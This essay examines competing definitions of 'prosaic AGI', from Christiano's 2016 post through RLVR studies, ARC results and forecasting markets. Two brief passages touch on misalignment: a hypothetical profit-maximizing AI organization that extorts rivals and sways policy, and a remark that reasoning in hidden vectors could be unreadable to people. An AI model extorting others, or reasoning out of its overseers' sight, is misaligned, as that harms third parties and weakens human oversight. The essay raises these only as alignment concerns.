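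Suppose the agent's developer collects each day's successful sessions and trains the model on them overnight. The lesson about date arithmetic then moves from a file into the weights. Saving sessions and training a model on examples of good work are both routine, and researchers have already combined them on a small scale. SOAR, which won second place in ARC Prize's paper awards, is a system that trains a language model on the records of its own searches for puzzle solutions. A product that does this every night for its customers would still be new.

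A further step is a model whose weights change after every exchange without degrading what it has already learned. This is full continual learning, one of the areas where Hassabis thinks AGI may still need a breakthrough.

The agent that saves notes is clearly within the middle definition, and most people would probably put the last system outside it. The nightly training is harder to classify. A generous reader of the list will accept it as ordinary training on new data, but a stricter reader will reject it because the standard products of 2026 normally keep their weights fixed while in use. If the first AGI learns overnight, these readers could disagree about whether it is prosaic even if they agree about how it works.

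## The wide definition: any AGI built without a new idea about intelligence

Under the wide definition, an AGI that learned like the agent that trains overnight would be prosaic, because building it would take engineering but no new discovery about how intelligence works. An AGI without a transformer would also be prosaic, as long as its builders used existing ideas about intelligence.

This is Christiano's own definition and the oldest of the three. His November 2016 post opens by describing prosaic AGI as AGI that turns up no "unknown unknowns" and doesn't reveal anything fundamentally new about what intelligence is. An unknown unknown is a question nobody had thought to ask. In 2016 researchers didn't know which network design would work best or how much computing power AGI would take, but they knew these questions were open, so an AGI built by answering them could still be prosaic.

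A little further on, Christiano describes prosaic AGI as able to replicate human behavior without involving "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. He seems to treat "reveal" and "involve" as equivalent, but a machine can reveal a new idea without involving one. GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Its builders had put no new idea about intelligence into it, since it was mostly a much larger GPT-2, but some people think the result revealed something fundamental about learning. The "involve" wording is easier to apply, because people can inspect what went into a machine but will argue for years about what they learned from it.

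Neither wording limits how capable the machine can be. The same post discusses prosaic superhuman AGI.

### What Christiano had in mind in 2016

Christiano thought a large neural network could plausibly replicate "fast" human cognition, meaning roughly what people do without deliberating. Coupling that network to simple mechanisms such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention might produce a human-level architecture. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train it.

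That is already much of the middle definition's list, apart from the transformer. Google researchers didn't publish the transformer until June 2017, seven months after the post, and in 2016 "attention" usually meant an extra component that helped a network pick out the relevant part of its input. "Prosaic" covered memory and reinforcement learning from the start, and people later narrowed it to mean scaled-up transformers.

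Christiano expected reinforcement learning because he thought other approaches would need new ideas to reach superhuman performance. Next-token prediction is presumably one of those approaches, because a network that predicts human text learns by imitating people. If he was right, nothing far above human level could meet the narrow definition. Companies later turned to reinforcement learning, but mostly because it was cheaper, so their choice doesn't show that there is a limit to what prediction alone can achieve.

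### Code that somebody could already write

Christiano also gave a practical way to recognize a prosaic design. People can already write code for it that might work, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment to the training settings, such as the size of the network. The code may well fail, but people could find that out by running it, without inventing anything first.

He contrasted this with the state of alignment research. The post mentions two appealing approaches. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the post in 2018, identifies them as inferring what people want from their behavior and having a system carry out instructions in ordinary language. Christiano wrote that nobody had any idea how to write code for either, and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. Commercial models now routinely carry out instructions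 in ordinary language, though whether they do so reliably enough to count as aligned is still in dispute.

His example of the gap was an organization run by a reinforcement learning system that maximizes the organization's profit. A program can calculate profit, so the training signal already exists. With powerful enough learning, the organization might beat human companies at making cheaper products, influencing government policy and extorting rivals. Its shareholders want profit, but probably not from extortion, and nobody had a way to turn what they actually want into a training signal.

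Taken literally, the criterion is far too broad, because "enough computing power" has no upper limit. A program could generate every possible computer program, shortest first, and run each one on a huge set of tests, with a time limit that increases as the search continues. A student could write the search loop in an afternoon. With unlimited computation, it would eventually find a program that passes, if one exists, so by this standard AGI has been prosaic since the first computers. Christiano obviously meant an amount of computation that someone might one day afford, but that amount depends on chips and budgets, so a criterion meant to be about ideas is partly about money.

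### Above 10%, and a question for someone in 1990

In 2016 Christiano thought there was a "reasonable chance (>10%)" that people would build prosaic AGI. He saw no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with lots of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of "how to think".

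The figure is only a lower bound, so someone who believed 15% and someone who believed 80% could both have agreed with it. A lower bound was enough for his argument that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. That argument also relied on the claims that lessons would transfer to other designs and that alignment work matters more if AGI comes early.

To show that the probability wasn't negligible, he imagined asking someone in 1990 to describe a concrete way that an AGI might work. He thought that person could easily have put 10–20% on the cluster of designs he was calling prosaic 26 years later. If the question had been what *prosaic* AGI would look like, the same person could have given that cluster 20–40%.

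The probability doubles although the designs are the same. A question about AGI in general covers every possible design, so some of the probability goes to designs that depend on discoveries nobody had made by 1990. A question about prosaic AGI excludes those designs, so the probabilities of the remaining ones must add up to 100%.

If every design in the cluster used only ideas available in 1990, the two answers fit together like this:

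*P*(cluster) = *P*(cluster, given that AGI is prosaic) × *P*(AGI is prosaic)

Dividing the two lower figures (10% / 20%) gives a 50% probability that AGI is prosaic, and so does dividing the two upper figures (20% / 40%). On those numbers, the imagined forecaster would think AGI about equally likely to need a new idea or not. Christiano didn't do this calculation, and his ranges are too wide to support it. Pairing 10% with 40% gives 25%, and pairing 20% with 20% gives 100%.

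The remaining probability matters more for someone choosing a research project. Even after assuming that AGI needs no new idea, the forecaster puts 60–80% on other designs. In 1990 these would have included expert systems, commercial products that applied rules written by human specialists. Someone could have been right that AGI would be prosaic and still have spent a career on aligning expert systems.

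Christiano was guessing what a sensible person could have said in 1990, since nobody was asked these questions then. By 2016 he knew which methods had succeeded, which makes it easy to overestimate how promising they had looked. The thought experiment supports the fairly modest claim that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning were a respectable guess long before they worked well.

### Why an alignment researcher might prefer this definition

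The best argument for the wide definition is that it separates cases where people can study alignment before AGI exists from cases where they can't. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, researchers have nothing to experiment on and may not be able to describe the problem. Christiano argued that if AGI comes from known ideas, the problem is nearly as tractable today as it would be if the AGI already existed. He thought having the real system might make researchers several times more efficient, but he didn't expect it to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

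Christiano argued that if prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers may already know what problem they will face, and if they can't do useful work on it now, that is a bad sign. He was replying to people who preferred to wait. Some of them said the field could deal with the problem when it arose, and others said nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about powerful AI.

His own proposal, iterated amplification, shows how early this kind of work can start. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyzes a version in which a person answers a question with a model's help, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones and passing those to the model. The model is then trained to imitate the answers that the two produce together, and the process repeats with the improved model as the assistant.

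The procedure needs only a system that people can train to imitate answers, which doesn't have to be a transformer. The summary of AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, adds that the procedure might also work for some systems that don't learn this way. Researchers could therefore look for its weaknesses years before anyone had a system worth aligning with it. Hubinger found a possible weakness. If some hard tasks need flashes of insight that people can't reproduce by splitting up the work, the trained model won't be good enough to compete.

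Not knowing details in advance does slow alignment research, and Christiano put a limit on how much. Suppose the right approach to alignment is completely different for each possible value of some unknown detail. Knowing the detail in advance then speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely value. Say there are three candidate architectures with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and work on one is useless for the others. A researcher who picks the most likely one has a 50% chance of doing useful work, compared with 100% for someone who already knows the answer, so knowing doubles the expected amount of useful work. This is an average, as Christiano explained when a reader questioned the formula, and a researcher who picks the wrong architecture could end up with far less useful work.

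The limit is reassuring only if there are few possible designs. With twenty equally likely designs, the factor is 20, and the case for starting now looks much weaker. Christiano expected a small number, because he thought large-scale architectural decisions were the details most likely to be critical. But a wider definition includes more designs, and some of them may have nothing in common except that their ingredients are familiar. His argument supports the wide definition only if prosaic designs are alike in the ways that matter for alignment.

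### New to whom?

There is no agreed test for "qualitatively new". For example, the 2017 transformer design kept attention, which was already in use, and removed most of the components researchers had combined with it. Two engineers may agree on every technical fact about the transformer and still disagree about whether it rearranged known parts or introduced the idea that made modern AI possible. Hindsight makes novelty harder to judge, since a successful idea tends to look obvious ten years later.

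It also isn't clear whose new idea would count. Issawiki's *Prosaic AI* compares the prosaic hypothesis with the view that intelligence has no "secret sauce", meaning no key insight behind general intelligence. On one interpretation, the prosaic hypothesis is only that *humans* won't make a conceptual breakthrough before they build AGI. An AI could still make one afterwards, and its abilities could then jump. People who deny there is a secret sauce make the stronger claim that there won't be a breakthrough at all.

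Issawiki also describes a possibility in which intelligence has a simple core algorithm, and training with enough computation finds it inside the network without any person having thought of it. This AGI would be prosaic under the human-only reading, because its builders contributed no new idea, but it would run on the kind of insight that the word "prosaic" was supposed to rule out. A language-model agent that falls short of AGI could also work as a researcher and invent a new learning algorithm, which its employer then uses to build AGI. That AGI would be prosaic too if only human ideas count, but nobody would have studied its design in advance, so the best argument for the wide definition wouldn't apply to it.

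Even a definition this wide excludes some kinds of AGI, though critics can also complain that it excludes almost nothing. It excludes an AGI that copies the brain's learning algorithms, if somebody has to work those out first, and one that depends on a new theory of reasoning of the kind MIRI was looking for. It would also exclude an AGI that needs the breakthroughs Hassabis thinks are still missing, if those turn out to be new ideas about intelligence rather than very good engineering.

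The wide definition covers most other designs, including combinations of neural networks with methods that researchers abandoned decades ago. A planner could assign a 90% probability to prosaic AGI under it and still have almost no idea what the machine will look like. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because a determined defender can trace the ingredients of nearly any invention to earlier papers.

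### How later writers restated it

Shah's 2018 summary keeps the phrase "qualitatively new ideas" but refers to systems that can outcompete humans, where Christiano had written about replicating human behavior. Shah's version permits the same methods but requires a more capable machine, so someone who adopted it should probably give prosaic AGI a slightly lower probability.

In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo writes that prosaic AGI doesn't require "breakthroughs in our understanding of intelligence". This definition is a bit wider than Christiano's. Engineers sometimes find a mechanism by trial and error and use it for years before anyone can explain it. If the mechanism is new enough, an AGI built on it would involve a qualitatively new idea without anyone understanding intelligence better. In 2026, Ngo used much the same standard when he judged that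 events had vindicated the prosaic picture.

Hubinger limited his 2020 survey to proposals for building advanced AI "under the current machine learning paradigm" and left out attempts to find a fundamentally different approach to AI. This scope is narrower in one respect than Christiano's definition, which would also include a hand-written reasoning program based entirely on old ideas, with no machine learning. Hubinger treated it as an open question whether powerful systems need reinforcement learning or whether a model could pick up agency by imitating people, so his survey allows for both the narrow and the middle definition. A year later, posting as evhub (2021), he used Christiano's word "prosaic" in the title of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*.

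Christiano spoke more loosely in the 2019 interview, where he talked about building AI with "anything like an extrapolation of existing techniques". The summary by AI Impacts describes prosaic AI as AI that looks like current systems. Looking like current systems is a different standard from containing no new ideas. A system could look just like today's but depend on one crucial new insight, or look unfamiliar but use only what researchers already knew in 2016.

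AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, an entry in an online guide for newcomers, makes the biggest change. It quotes Christiano's line about fundamentally new ideas and unknown unknowns, then restates the assumption "in other words" as the claim that the techniques already in use are sufficient to produce AGI "if scaled far enough".

The restatement is narrower than the sentence the entry quotes. Suppose researchers invent a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, and AGI turns out to depend on it. That AGI is prosaic under the quoted sentence, because the optimizer contains no new idea about intelligence, but not under the restatement, because the optimizer isn't a technique already in use. Christiano had listed optimization strategies among the details he expected people to learn while building prosaic AGI. A newcomer who reads the entry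 and then gives a probability could be answering Christiano's question or a much narrower one, depending on which sentence they remember.

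## When an added component counts as a new idea

The first AGI will probably contain at least one part that the bug-fixing agent lacks. Unless the narrow definition already excludes that AGI, someone has to decide whether the part counts as a known method or a new idea. Engineers can disagree about this even when they agree about how the part works.

Three tests make it less arbitrary to decide whether an added component counts as a new idea. Each test needs a cutoff date, and 1 January 2024 is useful because OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year.

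Passing any of three tests counts in favor of calling an added component prosaic. A component passes the code test if an engineer who had read everything published by a given date could have written a version that might work, on hardware somebody could afford. This test adds a date and a budget to Christiano's criterion. A component passes the name test if researchers were already publishing on it as a recognized line of work by then. It passes the learning test if it only changes how ordinary software calls the model, and fails if it changes what the system can learn.

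| Component | Code test | Name test | Learning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Pass | Pass, under other names | Disputed |
| Tool use | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Memory in files | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continual learning | Unclear | Pass | Fail |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors | Pass | Borderline | Probably fail |
| Non-transformer layers | Pass | Pass | Unclear |

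Tool use and memory files clearly don't count as new ideas. WebGPT already used a browser in 2021, and a memory file only changes the text of the next prompt.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *SmolTulu* (2024) traces the approach to STaR, a 2022 method for improving a model with its own reasoning, while *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) credits the idea of RLVR to two projects from 2024. In January 2024, RLVR would therefore count as either new or about two years old, depending on whether one dates it by the label or the practice.

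Non-transformer layers usually replace attention. Attention processes each new token using every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer instead uses a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, which keeps the computation per token constant but can lose details. Recurrent networks are decades older than the transformer. An AGI built from them would be prosaic only under the wide definition.

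### Continual learning and hidden vectors

The simplest form of continual learning takes a few lines of code. After each session, a training program calculates how to change every weight to make the good outputs more likely, then makes those changes. But the same weights hold everything else the model can do, so a few hundred updates about invoice dates might make it worse at French, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which adding a specialized behavior damaged a model's earlier knowledge when nobody controlled the mix of training data. Developers can mix old examples into every update, which takes extra computation, or protect the weights that older skills depend on, which leaves less room to learn anything new.

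Whether AGI needs continual learning is disputed. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that companies are paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But companies may want to sell Excel skills this year, regardless of what they expect in three years, and a model with enough built-in skills might help invent the learning method it lacks.

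A language model normally uses its last layer's list of numbers only to pick the next token, which discards most of the information in the list. A model that reasons in hidden vectors skips the token and feeds the list itself into the next pass. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits, though a network could reliably use far less than that.

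The code for reasoning in hidden vectors is short, but training is harder. Human writing contains no examples of hidden vectors to imitate, and each vector depends on the one before, so the computer can't process all positions of a training example at once as it does with ordinary text. If the method worked well, a model might learn ways of reasoning that don't fit into words. People couldn't read that reasoning, and none of these tests takes this into account.

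### Where the tests disagree

The tests disagree most about continual learning. It clearly passes the name test, since researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting for decades, but Hassabis lists it among the areas where AGI may still need a breakthrough. The name test is misleading here because the name of a line of research, such as "a cure for Alzheimer's", only shows that people want something.

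The code test gives no clear answer either, because the result depends on what "might work" means. An engineer in January 2024 could have written a program that updated a model every night. The program might have worked for a week, but probably not for a year of use by paying customers.

The code test can also fail because the engineer needs a description of the component, and that description can give away the idea. Telling a good engineer in 2016 to build a language network out of attention, without the recurrent parts, would have given away most of the transformer. The test works best for components that people can describe by what they do ("remembers last week's work") and worst for those that consist of one clever design choice.

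The learning test can miss large changes in ability. A web browser doesn't change a model's weights, but it lets the model answer questions about this morning's news. If a planner has to pick one test, the code test is the best, because checking an old program or paper can settle at least some arguments. The learning test is still worth applying, because a component that changes what a system can learn may make earlier experiments on that system a poor guide.

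### Chollet and Marcus on reasoning models

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, its second-generation reasoning model. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

Chollet concluded in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "architecture is everything". He thinks of a plain language model as a store of millions of small programs. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the program that fits and runs it, which works for familiar tasks but fails when a task needs a program that isn't in the store. He believed that o3 assembled new programs by searching through possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which were promising.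 According to The Decoder, he later pointed out that even GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored only about 10% on ARC. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the programmer Simon Willison wasn't sure that o3 still counted as an LLM.

The scores are good evidence that pretraining alone would not have solved these puzzles soon. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, and Chollet admitted that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked. OpenAI had also trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. Open reasoning models released soon after the test, such as DeepSeek-R1, answer by writing one long chain of text, with no separate search program. If o3 did the same, it was an ordinary transformer, and the changes were in its training and the length of its output.

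Even on Chollet's account, o3 does quite well on the name test, because its breakthrough results drew on an idea researchers already had. He recalled that Hassabis had hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was researching that idea, and wrote that the work had been "a long time coming".

In 2025, after every leading system failed the harder ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize said "very confidently" that AGI still needed new ideas. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. They call the refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a program for one task, the year's defining theme. A skeptic could say that this only adds a very old kind of programming to a better model.

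Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of pure deep learning, has argued for 25 years for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he bases his case on leaked source code from Claude Code. He writes that its central component has 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, all ordinary IF-THEN logic inside a deterministic loop. He also counts any model that runs code as partly symbolic, and concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, makes a scholarly case against "scaling is all you need".

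The length of a program doesn't show how much it contributes to an agent's performance. Measuring that requires changing the program while keeping the same model. When METR did this, Claude Opus 4.5 performed about as well in METR's own basic loop as in Claude Code. The basic loop is also symbolic code, so Marcus is right that the model needs some. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that thousands of lines of rules make the agent good.

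If a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, Marcus's claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods is much easier to defend. A common complaint is that the claim then hardly means anything, which goes slightly too far, because a bare model that solved the same tasks without running any code would refute it. Sutton doesn't accept the claim in its narrower sense, in which people build symbolic knowledge into the system by hand. He told Nature, in an article that Scientific American republished, that adding a more manually crafted element "is probably a mistake".

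Marcus writes that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field in the 1950s, would have recognized Claude Code's loop instantly. If so, the loop contains no new idea about intelligence. An AGI built this way would then be prosaic under the wide definition, so his evidence counts against only the narrow one.

People who call all this ordinary scaling have two main reasons. The first is that the central component is still a transformer, and the o3 preview did better when OpenAI used 172 times as much computation on each puzzle. The second is historical. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists test-time compute with the transformer and deep learning as a landmark discovery, but argues that new paradigms have mostly let scaling continue after an old method stopped producing gains. On this view, someone can extrapolate the overall trend without knowing which discovery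 will come next.

The same essay estimates how long the next big discovery will take, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has gone on, the longer it will probably continue. If *t* years have passed since the last discovery of a given size, the chance of waiting at least *x* more is *t* / (*t* + *x*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives an even chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. But if reasoning models were equally important, *t* is only two, which gives an even chance of another such discovery within two years. The forecast therefore depends on what counts as a new paradigm, which Chollet and his critics disagree about.

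### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

RLVR was the disputed entry in the table. Unlike most questions about novelty, whether it counts as a new idea has been studied experimentally. If training on checkable answers only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, RLVR looks like a better way of using a pretrained network. But it changes what the system can learn if it creates abilities the network never had.

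The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first to 80% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one can solve only the first.

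Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost every setting they tested. They compared base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained with RLVR, on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

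A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another. The pattern was the same in programming, where guesses rarely pass a full set of tests. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already produce them. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training would change it.

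ProRL, published in May 2025, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for far longer than usual. The training included measures to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform, such as periodically resetting the reference copy that limits how far training can move the model. ProRL argued that Yue's pattern appears where the base model already had plenty of relevant training, and that RLVR can substantially expand a model's reasoning elsewhere.

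*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then compared the ProRL models with their starting model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and the starting model both solved 2,388, only the ProRL model solved 48, and only the starting model solved 175. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average will fail to solve it at all in about 37% of runs of 4,096 attempts. But chance alone would be unlikely to make losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

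The results for individual tasks are more favorable to ProRL. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL team's argument. However, the starting model had already learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

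Another reply challenged the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure finds that RLVR improves reasoning at every number of attempts. This is a fair objection to large-*k* results in mathematics, where Yue's hand checks covered only a few dozen problems, but it doesn't explain the programming results.

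*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary RLVR would lower pass@*k* at large *k* even if it also taught the model something new. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, *p* is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied. In the paper's main experiment, continuing from the 5th pass through the training problems to the 20th raised single-attempt success from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number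 went from solvable to unsolved.

With the most common training method, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. The method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes score about +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero. Cai and colleagues got around this by having a stronger model write solutions to 20 well-chosen hard problems in each round before reinforcement learning began. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models, while plain RLVR was half a point below them. That is a large effect from very few examples, but the stronger model supplied the missing ideas, so the result can't show what reinforcement learning discovers alone.

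Studies of the networks' internals have reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end, and suggests that RLVR built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a network can gain a few features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

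Sharpening a model's old abilities may also give it new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers how accuracy compounds over multi-step tasks. If training raises a model's accuracy per step from 70% to 95%, its success rate on a 30-step solution rises from about one in 44,000 to about one in five, even though it has learned no new kind of step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly reports that RLVR may teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but that it remains unclear whether RLVR can teach completely new ones.

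On balance, RLVR as tested so far mostly draws out and combines abilities from pretraining, and adds a little. The published comparisons use models of roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they can't establish what happens in the far larger runs at leading companies. Large-*k* results also overstate how useful the base model is in practice. One correct answer among 255 wrong ones helps only someone who can check them all, and nobody has an easy way to do that for much of the work covered by the definition of AGI.

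The code test avoids this argument because people had already written simple versions of the method by 2022. Anyone who relies on the learning test has to say how many attempts count as being able to do something.

### How every method becomes prosaic

In December 2025, a LessWrong discussion about what to call today's AI systems raised a problem with defining "prosaic" by known techniques. Every technique eventually stops being new and so becomes prosaic. If people apply the definition on the day AGI arrives, the prediction that AGI will be prosaic can hardly fail, because its builders must have known the methods they used.

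Forecasters find it hard to notice when their own definition of prosaic AGI drifts. Someone who raised their probability of prosaic AGI from 40% in 2023 to 65% in 2026 may have learned something about what transformers can do. Or they may just have got used to reasoning models, which they would once have called a breakthrough and now count as familiar.

One commenter suggested, partly as a joke, attaching a date to the word, as in "2025!Prosaic AI", or the exact day if a year is too imprecise. The date limits "known methods" to those known by then, so later discoveries don't count, and people can check the forecast when AGI arrives.

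People can also use stamps to check their estimates for consistency. Anything known on 1 January 2024 was still known on 1 October 2026, so the probability of prosaic AGI with the later stamp can't be lower than with the earlier one. If a planner gives 40% with the 2024 stamp and 65% with the 2026 stamp, the 25-point difference is the probability that AGI will need something people learned between those dates and nothing they learned later. Without the stamps, a reader could mistake the two figures for a change of mind.

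One drawback of date-stamping is that someone has to decide whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's staff knew how its first reasoning model worked before anyone outside did, and an AGI built on a method that a company is keeping secret today would not qualify under an October 2026 stamp based on published work. A probability with a 2026 stamp also becomes less useful every year, because a planner in 2030 will want to know whether AGI will resemble the systems of 2030. But if everyone picks a new date, their estimates become hard to compare.

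Even with a cutoff date, whether an AGI counts as prosaic depends on how generally the known methods are described. Nobody had published the transformer when Christiano's post appeared in November 2016, so an AGI built around one would fail a strict test using that date, even though he had described large neural networks with memory, attention and reinforcement learning. The same AGI would pass if the known method were described more generally, as a big neural network that uses attention. A planner can reduce this ambiguity by listing a few borderline cases alongside the date and classifying them in advance, for example by accepting nightly retraining on the day's sessions and rejecting reasoning in hidden vectors.

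## How stated probabilities change with the definition

Anything that meets the narrow definition of prosaic AGI also meets the middle one, and anything that meets the middle one also meets the wide one, so a planner's probability of prosaic AGI cannot fall as the definition widens.

The differences between the probabilities are also forecasts. A planner might give prosaic AGI 5% under the narrow definition, 60% under the middle one and 85% under the wide one. The 55 points between narrow and middle are the planner's probability that AGI will need at least one of the standard additions, such as reinforcement learning or a scaffold, and nothing beyond them. The next 25 points cover an AGI built from familiar ideas but outside the standard recipe, for example from recurrent layers. The remaining 15% is for an AGI that needs a new idea about intelligence. Three people who share all these beliefs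 could seem to disagree if each used a different definition and gave only the resulting number.

The rule holds only if the rest of the question stays the same, including what counts as AGI and whether forecasters should assume that AGI arrives. Someone might think AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it does, a 50% chance of being prosaic. That person should answer 20% to "Will there be prosaic AGI by 2030?" and 50% to "If AGI arrives by 2030, will it be prosaic?"

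### Estimates from 7% to 95%

Some of the available probabilities come from Manifold, where people bet play money on future events and the price of a bet is read as a probability. In *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, traders choose among four routes to AGI: transformers that keep scaling, transformers plus breakthroughs that build on them, some other large foundation model, and a paradigm shift such as LeCun's JEPA. *Will tweaking current Large Language Models* is a yes-or-no market on whether the current kind of language model will lead to AGI. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* concerns only the network's architecture.

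Matthew Barnett wrote a much broader question on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people enter probabilities directly instead of betting. *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* covers any system built on neural networks with many layers, whether or not they are transformers.

The figure people quote most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025).

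| Route to AGI | Date | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, which "scale the best" | May 2026 | Manifold, 9 traders | 7% |
| "Tweaking current Large Language Models" | May 2026 | Manifold, 27 traders | 19% |
| "Scaling up current AI approaches" | March 2025 | AAAI, 475 people in the whole survey | 76% of respondents: "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| "A transformer model" | February 2026 | Manifold traders | 44% |
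| Transformers, with or without breakthroughs | May 2026 | The same 9 traders | 57% |
| Any large foundation model, with or without breakthroughs | May 2026 | The same 9 traders | 62% |
| "Based on deep learning" | Around October 2024 | Barnett's question, 267 forecasters | Median 95%, mean 84.8% |

The 57% is the sum of two prices in the four-way market (7% + 50%), and the 62% adds another 5% for other foundation models. That market is the cleanest comparison in the table because the same people priced every option at the same time. Widening the definition to allow breakthroughs on top of transformers raises the probability from 7% to 57% without any change in the traders' beliefs.

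The market doesn't give a probability for the middle definition. A trader who expects AGI from a transformer with reinforcement learning, tools and memory has to decide whether those additions are part of scaling transformers or count as breakthroughs, because there is no option in between. The probability of prosaic AGI under the middle definition could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 57%. The market is also weak evidence because it has only nine traders and about 127 units of play money. Its AI-generated resolution criteria are for a "YES" or "NO" outcome, which is little help with four options.

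The 19% market sounds narrow but is fairly close to the middle definition. In a comment, a Manifold user explained that a system whose core is a language model still counts if it has added memory, separate models for images and audio, evaluators that check the output, or software that splits a request into parts. If Google reached AGI with a descendant of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, that wouldn't count, even if the system used a language model to write its text.

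This makes 19% look very low beside the other market's 57%, especially since the required ability is only that of an average adult. Timing may explain part of the gap. The market is set to close in 2030, and as the example above shows, a trader who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will come from language models could price a 2030 deadline at around 20%. But according to its description, the market will be extended "as needed", so nobody can tell how much of the price reflects doubts about the date.

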